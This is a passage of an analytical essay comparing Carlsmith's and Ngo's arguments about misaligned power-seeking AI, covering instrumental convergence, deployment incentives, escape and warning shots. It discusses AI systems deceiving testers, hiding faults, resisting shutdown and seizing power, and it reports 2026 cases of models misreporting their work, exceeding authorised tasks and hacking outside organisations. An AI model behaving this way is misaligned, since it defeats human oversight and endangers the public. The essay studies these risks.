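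Not all misalignment threatens humanity's future. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply both town A and town B, but a problem with its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain kinds of storm. This misaligned behaviour could do the people of town B a lot of harm. But Carlsmith considers the system much less dangerous than one that hacks into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or stops engineers from taking it off the grid.

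He therefore defines another pair of terms that cover only misaligned power-seeking ("PS"), in which a system actively tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers didn't intend, because of problems with its objectives.

| | On any physically possible input | On the inputs it will in fact receive |
|---|---|---|
| No misaligned behaviour | Fully aligned | Practically aligned |
| No misaligned power-seeking | Fully PS-aligned | Practically PS-aligned |

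The grid system isn't fully aligned, because it would cut off town B in some possible storms. It is still practically aligned if no such storm ever comes. If one does come, the system isn't practically aligned, but it remains fully PS-aligned as long as no possible input would make it seek power. If it would also lock the engineers out of the control room in the very worst storms, it isn't fully PS-aligned, and if one of those storms comes, it isn't practically PS-aligned either.

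C3 requires only that a safe system be practically PS-aligned, which is the least demanding standard in the table. The system can have goals nobody wants, as long as it never actually seeks power in unintended ways because of them. Such a superintelligence would still make N3 true.

### Why the goals might go wrong

Carlsmith describes two ways the tools for shaping an AI's goals can fail, and his examples support N3 at least as directly as they support C3.

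Designers often have to use a proxy, something that usually accompanies the behaviour they want but can occur without it. Researchers rewarded one AI system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, trained with human feedback to grasp an object, learned to move its hand so that it only looked as if it was grasping. Carlsmith accepts that mistakes like these are generally easy to fix in weak systems, but he expects them to get harder to anticipate as AI gets better at finding strategies people wouldn't think of, an ability that is also a large part of what makes it useful.

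An AI could end up with the wrong goal even if designers could measure exactly the behaviour they wanted. Much of machine learning is a search for systems that score well, and a system can score well while pursuing something else. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in which an AI learns to find its way out of mazes. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the AI may learn to look for green arrows, and would then go to the arrow even when the exit is elsewhere. Carlsmith also cites an evolutionary simulation by Ackley and Littman in which trees hid the agents from predators. The agents became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them.

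Ngo similarly argues in the introduction to *AGI safety from first principles* that people should think of the objective functions they use in training as tools for shaping an agent's motivations, not as specifications of the goals they want it to have.

Understanding human wishes better wouldn't solve this by itself, because a system can know what people want without wanting it too. Carlsmith imagines agents that learn to model humans very well while training to get bananas. They might behave exactly as people wish whenever someone rewards them with bananas, but still care only about bananas.

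C3 also requires these problems to make safe systems much harder to build. Carlsmith argues that safety generally takes extra work. For example, it is easier to build a plane that can fly than one that flies reliably in many conditions. AI adds unusual difficulties because people may not understand how a very capable system thinks, and the system may be trying to pass their tests. He gives a rudimentary example of the second difficulty from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated. Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there.

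Carlsmith nevertheless gives C3 a probability of only 40%. He thinks full PS-alignment will be very difficult, but he is much less sure that practical PS-alignment will be, because designers can achieve it without getting a system's goals entirely right. They can also limit its abilities, or control its options and incentives. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor who only wants money for himself. The client pays him for his work and keeps him out of the company bank account, which works well unless he is a very good hacker.

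Such precautions count against C3 because they make it easier to build a safe system, but they leave the contractor just as selfish, so N3 is unaffected. In Ngo's argument they belong under N4, with the other constraints on deployed systems.

### From misaligned goals to power-seeking

To get from misaligned goals to power-seeking, both Ngo and Carlsmith rely on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different objectives will tend to seek power because power helps to achieve most objectives. Carlsmith formulates it specifically for APS systems. Suppose that an APS system isn't fully aligned, and that some of its misaligned behaviour involves strategic planning in pursuit of problematic objectives. Then, he says, people should expect by default that it isn't fully PS-aligned either. He expects a system to seek power in a given situation if it meets three conditions:

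1. The system would make plans in pursuit of problematic objectives in that situation.
2. Gaining or keeping power would help it to achieve those objectives.
3. Its model of the world is good enough for it to recognise this, as C1's strategic awareness more or less guarantees.

Carlsmith thinks power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition. He suggests thinking of power as having more options, since the more outcomes an agent can bring about, the more likely they are to include one it prefers. He also repeats Bostrom's list of things that would help an agent with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping its current goals, improving its own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

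Carlsmith's main example from real systems is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave neither team any direct reward for using the available blocks and ramps. The hiders still learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out of their room. When the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them, although they had no obvious use for it. Carlsmith doesn't rely much on this example because it isn't clear how much the agents were planning, and nobody was trying to train them not to take control of objects.

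Instrumental convergence doesn't establish C4 by itself. It implies that a misaligned system would seek power on some possible inputs, but C4 requires deployed systems to receive such inputs and to do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. Some misaligned power-seeking would be fairly harmless. Carlsmith gives the example of a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does what humans tell it to.

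### Three ways AI could gain power

Ngo discusses instrumental convergence before he gets to N3, in the "Goals and Agency" part of *AGI safety from first principles*. There he distinguishes three ways in which AI systems might end up with too much power over humans:

- They pursue power as a means to other goals.
- They pursue power for its own sake.
- They gain power without aiming for it, for example because humans gave it to them.

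Ngo mostly discusses power as a means, which is where he needs instrumental convergence. He discusses instrumental convergence as part of N2 because he thinks it leads to dangerous behaviour only in agents that have large-scale goals and keep pursuing power even when this leads to extreme outcomes. Carlsmith uses the words "by default" to allow for exceptions.

An AI might come to want power for its own sake because seeking power helped it do well in training, much as evolution gave humans a drive for power. Such an AI doesn't need to work out that power is useful, and Ngo notes that it could lack many of his six traits of agency and still be dangerous.

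AI systems can also gain power without having it as a goal. Ngo's example is an agent that is very good at playing the stock market but has no understanding of how its trading affects society. Its designers may have built it to accumulate power, but the agent itself doesn't have that goal. He regards cases like this as largely outside the scope of his report, which is about dangers from what advanced AI does intentionally.

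Carlsmith also argues mainly about power as a means, though he acknowledges in a footnote that AI systems could come to want power intrinsically and refers readers to Ngo. C3 and C4 would still cover such systems, since an unintended desire for power is a problem with a system's objectives, but he doesn't argue that they are likely. The stock-market agent, by contrast, doesn't meet his definition of power-seeking, which requires active efforts to gain or keep power. It would meet the definition if it later resisted people's attempts to take its money away.

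### Objections from human behaviour

Most people don't devote their lives to gaining power, although they can plan and know roughly what power could do for them. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Carlsmith quotes, objects that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors".

Carlsmith replies that people's restraint depends on their circumstances. They are about as capable as the people around them, laws and social pressure hold them back, and many ways of gaining power would violate their ethics. Most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because the likely return isn't worth the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI system much more capable than everyone around it may have many ways to gain power that take it just as little effort.

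Ngo gives a different explanation in the comments on *AGI safety from first principles*. Someone who wants a coffee could slightly raise their chance of getting one by ordering ten. They might decide against this to save money, which fits Carlsmith's explanation. But they might also think of their goal as just getting a coffee, not as getting one with the highest possible probability, so ordering ten never occurs to them. Ngo says that some people treat all their goals this way, and asks why an AI couldn't too.

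The two explanations lead to different predictions. If people hold back because power is hard to get, then AI systems that can get it easily will seek more of it. If people hold back because of how they think about their goals, greater capability won't necessarily change much. The billion-dollar cheque is weak evidence for Carlsmith, because people can see the point of picking it up without taking an ordinary goal to extremes.

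Other sceptics argue that humans seek power only because evolution selected for it, and that AI will have a different history. Carlsmith answers that his argument rests on the usefulness of power, not on an inference from human ambition, and that power is just as useful to a system that didn't evolve. He adds that some ways of training AI resemble evolution.

The objection weakens the use of humans as evidence. Ngo points out in *AGI safety from first principles* that it is hard to tell how much of humans' influence-seeking comes from reasoning about what power is good for, because they also have an inbuilt drive towards power. Humans also took over the world without anyone having to plan it over centuries. Many individuals each expanded their influence a little, such as by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. Human history therefore shows that many modest acts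 of power-seeking can add up, but it is weaker evidence that any intelligent planner will discover the value of power for itself.

### Training AI not to consider seeking power

Carlsmith stresses that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim and might not hold for the systems people build. He imagines an APS version of the grid system that makes strategic plans to send electricity only to town A, but never considers plans that involve seeking power. Training could conceivably produce systems like this. Developers will select strongly against any power-seeking they can see, and this may also teach the systems not to think about it. Carlsmith says it would be great news if such systems were easy to train.

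Carlsmith doubts that a system pursuing a bad objective, with a model of the world that shows how power would help, would consistently ignore this, which he calls "a delicate dance". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, suggested to him that humans offer a parallel, since they rarely consider plans that involve murder, perhaps because they have thoroughly learned not to. Carlsmith replies that murder hardly ever serves people's aims, partly because they are opposed to it in itself. He expects that people would consider it much more in a violent and lawless place where it often did serve their aims.

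Developers might instead give the grid system objectives under which any plan involving unintended power-seeking would score very badly. Carlsmith thinks this is probably about as hard as giving it good objectives in general. He also admits that the line between disliking a plan and never considering it is blurry.

He also sketches a version of the argument that doesn't mention planning or awareness. If a system reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome in many complex situations, people should expect it to do so in new ones, including those where seeking power is the way to do it. But this expectation is weaker if training has rewarded the system for getting those outcomes without visibly seeking power. A good deal of C3 depends on how much weaker it is, which is an empirical question.

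### The power-seeking theorems

Some researchers have tried to support instrumental convergence with mathematics. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is about Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. It replaces the vague question of whether "most" agents would resist shutdown with one that has a numerical answer. How likely is it that avoiding shutdown is the best thing for an agent to do, given some prior beliefs about its goals, knowledge of its environment and the assumption that it acts optimally?

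A toy example illustrates Carlsmith's point about options and shows why the answer can be "very likely". Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, that staying on lets an agent choose between nine others, and that the values it places on the ten outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so staying on is the best choice with probability 9/10. With 99 other outcomes, the probability is 99/100.

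The calculation depends on picking the agent's goals at random, which developers don't do. If 95% of trained agents prefer shutdown to everything else when their operators ask for it, then staying on is the best choice for only 5% of them, no matter how many other outcomes there are. The post's stated aim is only to illustrate "a regularity in optimal action across different goals".

According to a reader of *AGI safety from first principles*, Garfinkel similarly objected that the classic arguments show that most possible agents of a certain kind would behave badly, but not that people are likely to build such agents. Ngo said that this objection hadn't inspired his approach, but that he liked the connection. He tries to fill the gap with N2.

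In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. He roughly defines instrumental convergence as the idea that a wide variety of agents will find power conducive to their goals, "and hence will pursue power". A theorem about optimal choices mainly supports the claim that power is conducive to many goals. Concluding that real AI systems will pursue power also requires knowing something about how they choose and what goals training has given them.

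Carlsmith can accept most of this, because he mentions the theorems only in a footnote, as a formal version of a similar argument. His case rests on what a strategic planner would do if power helped it achieve a bad objective. But he still has to explain why such a planner would seek power by default. In a later paper, Thorstad finds all the leading defences of instrumental convergence inadequate, which challenges Carlsmith more directly.

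### Later philosophical work

Other philosophers have examined more carefully how much of the instrumental convergence thesis holds. In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) asks what decision theory implies about an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds that instrumental rationality makes some kinds of choice more likely than others, including choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom had conjectured, choices that preserve the agent's own desires.

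These biases give Carlsmith some support, but a preference for leaving less to chance falls far short of a plan to take over the world. That preference could be dangerous if the agent was mainly uncertain about what humans would do next. It could also make the agent cautious, since the outcome of trying to seize power is uncertain.

Even the preservation of desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to do what that goal requires. One could reply that an agent that expects to lose its goal tomorrow still has it today, and can see that keeping it would help achieve it. If Ward and her colleagues are right, AI systems have less reason to resist retraining. But their conclusion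 doesn't affect the other items on Bostrom's list, so an AI could still want money or computing power for whatever goal it had at the time.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version of the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One natural account is that something promotes a goal if it makes success more probable than some alternative would. The result then depends on the alternative. Hacking into a bank gives an AI a better chance of funding its project than doing nothing, but perhaps a worse one than asking its owners for the money. Carlsmith's second condition is that power would help the system achieve its objectives, and whether a system meets it can likewise depend on what having power is compared with.

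Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines instrumental convergence and power-seeking within an abstract decision-theoretic framework. He concludes that the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal contains at least some truth, but may not be very useful for prediction, because it isn't always possible to rank an agent's options by how much power they give it. Suppose an AI can either take control of a large bank or gain the trust of a government. Each would allow it to do things that the other wouldn't, so it may not be possible to say which gives it more power. The ranking is easier when one option offers everything the other does and more. For example, staying on with the ability to shut down later arguably gives an AI more power than shutting down now.

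Doubts about instrumental convergence affect the two arguments in different places. Someone who thinks misaligned systems will rarely seek power can accept N3. They will instead reject N2 if they think the systems' goals will be too small, or N4 if they think even systems with large goals won't try to take control. In Carlsmith's argument, the same person should already doubt C3, because if misaligned systems rarely seek power, a practically PS-aligned system isn't especially hard to build, however bad its goals are.

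## Incentives to build and deploy misaligned systems

Carlsmith appeals to incentives three times in the power-seeking argument. In C2, he claims that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems. In C3, he compares safe systems with unsafe ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy". In C4, he assumes that somebody deploys some of the unsafe ones, and he defends this with an account of how developers decide. Ngo has no premise about incentives and simply writes that humans will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.

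Without the phrase, C3 would be almost trivial. A safe house-cleaning robot is obviously harder to build than one that kills the owner's cat, but that is little evidence of danger, because nobody would buy the second robot. C3 is about unsafe systems that somebody would have a reason to use.

### Why people would build APS systems

Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate the tasks that bring power, such as research and engineering. C2 adds that they will have strong incentives to do so with systems that plan and are strategically aware. He gives several reasons to doubt this. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, and specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. The AI systems of 2021 mostly worked without planning. Developers might also avoid APS systems because of the danger, or because the systems might deserve moral concern.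 He thinks APS systems may turn out not to matter much.

Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems, mainly because they would be so useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all involve choosing actions by their likely results, often in new situations that leave little room for trial and error. A system that can't do this will be of limited help. Strategic awareness is also useful, since a system that works among people has to understand what is going on around it. Humans could do the planning and leave the rest to machines, but Carlsmith expects pressure to automate the planning too as humans become the slowest part of the process.

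His second ground is that available techniques may lead developers to build APS systems even for tasks that don't require them. Many useful tasks have little training data, so the most efficient way to automate them may be to train agents with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt those agents to each task. Training on huge amounts of internet text also makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation.

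The third is that planning and strategic awareness may appear as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. A system trained only to predict text might start making plans because plans help it predict, and its designers might not be able to tell. A system could also work out strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless to the people who supplied it.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" in an unusual sense that includes incentives to make things with unwanted by-products. In his example, people will pay a lot for tables, and the cheapest way to make them is out of flammable wood. He would then say that there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much, or more, for tables that don't burn.

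The example fits his second ground best. If planning is useful in itself, an APS system is more like firewood, which people buy because it burns. This difference affects how easily C2 could turn out false. A cheap fire-resistant wood would end the incentive to make flammable tables, but not the demand for firewood. Similarly, a better way to train non-planning systems would remove the incentive that comes from current techniques, but not the incentive from usefulness. Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness and says he would be substantially comforted if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

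He is still cautious about relying on this reason. People have often argued that because humans do a task using some ability, AI will need that ability too, and he thinks these predictions have a poor record. For example, someone might have expected a self-driving car to need a broad understanding of the world, but the self-driving cars of 2021 had little of it.

### What Ngo's "we'll build" covers

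Ngo's reasons for N1, such as the physical limits of the brain, mostly support the claim that superhuman AI is possible and don't explain why anyone would want it. His examples do imply some demand, since an AI chief executive, for instance, only matters if somebody wants an AI to do that job.

*AGI safety from first principles* argues that AIs will pursue goals "because goal-directedness is reinforced in many training environments", whether or not their developers want them to. This argument for agency is close to Carlsmith's second and third grounds, and Carlsmith credits Ngo with suggesting the point about first training agents and then adapting them.

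In his interview with Filan, Ngo said he expected AGIs to take on more and more of the thinking involved in whatever people want done. He thought people would need regulation or government to stop AGIs from assuming too much control, since he doubted that anyone could build such a limit into the technology. He also expected the world to react too slowly unless it prepared in advance, and pointed out that it took decades to take global warming seriously. So Ngo treats building AGIs and handing work over to them as the default.

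N1 and N2 imply C1, apart from its deadline. C2 doesn't strictly follow, because people sometimes build things that hardly anyone has a strong reason to build. But C2 matters to the power-seeking argument mainly because it makes APS systems likely to exist, and Ngo directly asserts that his AIs will exist. Carlsmith has no separate premise that people will build APS systems. C4 implies it, since people have to build a system before they can deploy it.

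"We'll build" therefore covers C1 and the part of C4 that says the systems exist, and it makes C2 unnecessary. It doesn't cover the rest of C4, which says that the systems are deployed, receive inputs that lead them to seek power, and do enormous damage. N1 would still be true if a company built a superintelligence and never connected it to anything.

Ngo covers this possibility under N4, which summarises the "Control" section of his report. He asks how tightly people constrain deployed AIs, so he treats deployment as a matter of degree, and he considers it only after arguing that the AIs' goals are misaligned. Carlsmith treats deployment as a single event, like a product launch, but admits that this is a simplification. OpenAI, for example, at first gave only some people access to its language model GPT-3, and then offered a limited service that it still controlled.

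The same doubt can therefore count against different premises in the two arguments. Someone who thinks that AI without goals will do all the valuable work should reject C2, but they can accept N1, which doesn't require goals, and object to N2. Someone who thinks that developers will never let a dangerous system out of the laboratory should reject C4, but they have no reason to object to Ngo's argument before N4.

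### How a developer decides

Carlsmith imagines people at a company, laboratory or government deciding whether to deploy, further test, retrain or scrap an APS system that will in fact seek power in unintended ways. He explains why they might deploy it by considering what they believe about the system and what they stand to gain or lose.

The people who build or deploy a system may not know that it is misaligned. How accurately they judge this depends on how much effort they put into testing, how good their tools are, and how closely the tests resemble the conditions the system will meet later. It also depends on whether the field has seen such problems before and whether the system is deceiving them.

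The possible gains from building and deploying an AI system include profit, power, prestige, cures for diseases and the thrill of discovery. Developers may also want to keep up with a competitor, or to stop somebody else from deploying a similar system first. Some of these gains don't depend on the system being safe. A company can make money from a system for a year before the system causes any trouble, and may expect to contain the trouble when it comes. Reasons not to deploy a misaligned system include lost sales, lawsuits, regulation, damage to the company's reputation, harm to the decision-makers and their families, and concern for everyone else.

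Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on any of this, but a simple calculation shows how the parts fit together. If *p* is a company's confidence that its system is safe, the expected value of deploying it is

*p* × (value if safe) + (1 − *p*) × (value if unsafe).

Suppose the company would gain $10 billion from a safe system and lose $50 billion from an unsafe one. If it is 80% confident that the system is safe, it expects to lose $2 billion by deploying, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. If it is 95% confident, it expects to gain $7 billion. The company should deploy if its confidence is above about 83%, so a system that fools its testers only has to raise their confidence above that point.

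### What makes a bad decision more likely

Carlsmith identifies four factors that make dangerous deployment more likely. One is that developers may not bear all the harm their mistakes cause, as with carbon emissions. In the example above, suppose an unsafe system would also cost everyone else $1 trillion. If the company is 95% confident that the system is safe, it still expects to gain $7 billion, but the company and everyone else together expect to lose $43 billion, not counting any benefit to the public.

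Carlsmith notes that this differs from climate change because a severe enough failure could kill the decision-makers too, perhaps immediately. He doesn't think this danger would always stop them, because any single deployment may add very little to the overall risk, and people have often been willing to risk their lives for power, glory, a cause or a scientific discovery.

Competition can increase the pressure to deploy risky systems. Suppose the company that is only 80% confident would lose $5 billion worth of customers to a rival if it waited. Deploying now costs less than waiting, so it deploys. The rival may then cut its testing to keep up, which puts more pressure on the first company. In the worst case, every company has to keep taking larger risks or drop out.

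The number of developers matters even if most of them are careful. If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%. With fifty developers it is about 64%. The chances won't be independent, because if alignment turns out to be easy, it will probably be easy for everyone. But developers will differ in how confident they are and how much risk they accept. Carlsmith points out that those who spend less on alignment may improve their systems faster, so the least cautious developers could end up with the most powerful systems. He also notes, however, that responsible developers may tend to have more money and talent.

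His third factor is usefulness, which mostly favours safety. Even a reckless company won't deploy a system that obviously ignores instructions. The danger comes from systems that perform so well in tests that it is hard not to use them. A system might behave well throughout testing without any deception, then encounter a situation after deployment that nobody thought to test.

Deception is the fourth factor. Carlsmith expects early AI systems to deceive people clumsily, like children whose lies adults easily see through. Developers would learn from this, but learning to catch a child's lies does little to prepare someone to catch those of a much cleverer adult. A capable system would also have a reason to make people think they had solved AI deception. It might even appeal to their concern about how they ought to treat it, which would work equally well whether or not the concern was justified.

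To show how the pressure builds, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much more intelligent than humans. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory and work for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines, clean energy technology and winning political strategies, but they don't care about helping people, and would take power if that got them more food. Then a pandemic breaks out, and everyone knows the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine. He thinks some people would use the chimpanzees even if they knew the risks, and that those who refused would lose elections and fall behind in business. People would rely on the chimpanzees for more and more, and eventually the chimpanzees would get a chance to take power.

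The example shows persuasively why people would be tempted, but it leaves out most of what normally restrains them, such as regulators who inspect the laboratory or sellers who offer a safer breed.

### The case for expecting restraint

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that people may just use less AI if it is hard to make safe. He expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are common, and perhaps too safe, if waiting for them keeps worse human drivers on the road for longer. Unsafe products can also be ruinous. He cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first but haven't abandoned safety, possibly because markets, regulation and legal liability prevent it.

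The Boeing case supports both sides. Few companies have stronger reasons than an aircraft manufacturer to avoid accidents, but Boeing still sold the plane, and regulators approved it. Boeing faced the consequences only after people had died. Those consequences may well make the next aircraft safer, but this kind of restraint works only if failures are small enough to learn from.

Drugs are a better example for the sceptic, because regulators require evidence of safety before a company can sell them. But a drug doesn't behave differently in a trial, whereas an AI system could if it can recognise that it is being tested. The same rule would then give less protection. So the case for restraint is strongest for faults that show up in tests, which are the faults that worry Carlsmith least.

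### Decisions in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the kind of competitive pressure Carlsmith describes, although the pledge covered developing AI systems as well as deploying them.

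In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive later defended continued AI development in terms that closely match Carlsmith's model. Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The first two are reasons to go ahead, and the third is a belief about alignment. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

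OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September even though it had classed the model's cyber abilities as "critical", its highest level of concern. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this rating meant that the model, with the right tools and access, could find new security flaws and attack secure systems without step-by-step human help. But Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

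Limited access falls between deploying a system and holding it back, so Ngo's idea of more or less constrained deployment fits better here than Carlsmith's treatment of deployment as a single event. But limiting access mainly protects against people who would misuse the model, and does less about what the model might do by itself. Mint also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

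Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) explained in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. In this case, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, but OpenAI was struggling to make it persistent without making it overstep its limits.

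OpenAI gave something up by cancelling the release. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, relaying the Wall Street Journal's account, called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, customers it competes with Anthropic to win. But OpenAI still had other models to sell. It had added two other GPT-6 models the week before and planned to release more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it also kept refining the underlying model.

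The GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that a company will hold back even a very capable product if it has visible faults. It is much weaker evidence about systems that hide their faults, because OpenAI found GPT-6.1's faults in its own tests. A model that behaved perfectly in every test and misbehaved afterwards would have gone on sale in October.

In contrast to its February decision, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. It also delayed the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei considered a six-week delay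 substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

He described the delays as costly, but investors don't seem to have minded. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had gone public on 19 November and that its shares rose on news of the pause. One rise in a share price is weak evidence, especially for a company whose value had swung by hundreds of billions of dollars since its debut, but it does count against the idea that investors always punish caution.

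Amodei believes that competition can also push companies towards safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but he accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

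He isn't relying on the market alone and wants regulators to have the power to block releases, training and internal use if they judge the risks unacceptable. OpenAI had argued in June that no single company should decide the pace of AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If both companies believed their existing incentives were enough, they would have less reason to ask for rules.

Carlsmith's model can explain all of these decisions, which is partly a weakness. It lists many factors without weighting them, so it could have explained the opposite decisions almost as well. It is more useful for showing that a sceptic would have to establish either that developers' confidence in their systems is usually justified, or that the penalties for being wrong are large enough to make them wait until it is justified.

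### Systems that get out without release

A system can also gain influence without anyone deciding to release it, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. For example, it might break out of its training environment, or find some other way to influence the outside world, before its developers have deployed it. Carlsmith generally prefers problems to appear before deployment, because developers have more control at that stage, but a capable enough system could do serious harm even then.

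Several AI models gained access to outside computers during tests in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists other cases. Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test of its cyber abilities, in one case by guessing passwords. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it access to the internet.

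These cases show that test environments can fail to contain a model's actions, but they don't by themselves show that the models had bad objectives. If testers accidentally connect a model to the real internet and tell it to break into a computer, it may attack a real company while trying to do what they asked. Carlsmith would count that as unintended but not misaligned behaviour.

His definition of "deployed" in C4 covers systems that escape, because a system can leave testing and gain real-world influence without anyone's permission. C4 also requires about $1 trillion of damage, which a system could hardly cause without real-world influence. The word "deployed" therefore excludes very little that meets C4's other conditions.

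It can still mislead a reader who is estimating how likely C4 is. Carlsmith uses beliefs, benefits and costs to explain why people would choose to deploy a system, but a system can escape without anyone choosing to deploy it. Someone who concluded that no company would knowingly release a dangerous system would still have to add the chance that one escapes. Theft is different because the thief decides to deploy the system. It belongs with the problem of having many developers, some of them careless.

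Use inside a company is harder to classify as deployment. A model that writes code or does research for its own developers may have a lot of influence before any customer sees it. Carlsmith's definition allows for influence that works through people following a system's instructions, so internal use could count. Companies may still apply a lower standard to it. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" when it ships them to users, Israel National News reported. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News.

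Ngo's argument doesn't need a distinction between intended and unintended deployment. The truth of N1 to N3 doesn't depend on whether the AIs are on sale, in use inside a company or locked in a laboratory. N4 concerns whether they would gain control, and an escape is one way people can fail to constrain them. They might also gain control without escaping, because humans gave them power, which is one of the routes Ngo lists in *AGI safety from first principles*.

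## Warning shots and correction

People may notice when an AI system starts seeking power and stop it before it gets very far. Carlsmith calls this correction. Neither he nor Ngo has a premise about it, but both arguments depend on how well it works.

Correction is sometimes easy. A laboratory might notice that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, and shut the system down. It would be much harder to stop a system that had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Carlsmith calls the early, manageable cases "warning shots", in which a comparatively weak but strategically aware system seeks power in a misaligned way, and people notice and correct it.

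Carlsmith expects warning shots if practical PS-alignment is a problem, because weak systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting what people will catch. Researchers may even cause some deliberately, by trying to provoke misaligned power-seeking in an environment they are confident they can control. But some of the most worrying behaviour, such as acting aligned in tests while planning to seek power later, requires a fairly sophisticated system. Carlsmith doesn't think that GPT-3 giving people false information counts as a warning of that kind.

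Other things equal, he would prefer the warnings to come early, when the systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to work out what went wrong. If highly capable agents arrived a few months after the first serious warning, there would be little time for new research. But some decisions can be made quickly. As Garfinkel pointed out to him, a company can recall a product without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

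### Where each argument puts them

Carlsmith discusses warning shots in his chapter "Correction". Most of the chapter is about C5, because he asks whether people could still avert a catastrophe after deployed systems had started seeking power. But when he assigns his probabilities, warning shots are the first reason he gives for thinking that C4 might be false. He expects a good number of them before any really high-impact failure, so C4 can be true only if people haven't responded to them adequately.

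Correction prompted by a warning makes C4 less likely if it comes before deployed systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage. For example, a laboratory might catch a system lying to its testers and scrap the design, so that nobody deploys it. Once the damage reaches a trillion dollars, C4 is already true, and later correction can only affect C5.

An early enough scare could also affect the premises before C4. It might lead to research that makes safe systems easier to build, which would count against C3, or to a ban that weakens the incentives in C2. Carlsmith expects early failures to change developers' beliefs, incentives and constraints, but he doesn't assign these effects to particular premises.

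Ngo deals with correction under N4, in the "Control" section of *AGI safety from first principles*. He notes that taking over the world is very hard, partly because people in power usually act when they see their position eroding. He also thinks that once the problem is more concrete, people may find solutions they had missed. He discusses four factors that affect whether humans could stay in control of AGIs that aren't fully aligned.

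- Speed of AI development: if AI goes from human level to superintelligence in weeks rather than decades, people will have much less time to react.
- Transparency: if people can understand what a system is thinking, they can shut it down before it carries out a harmful plan.
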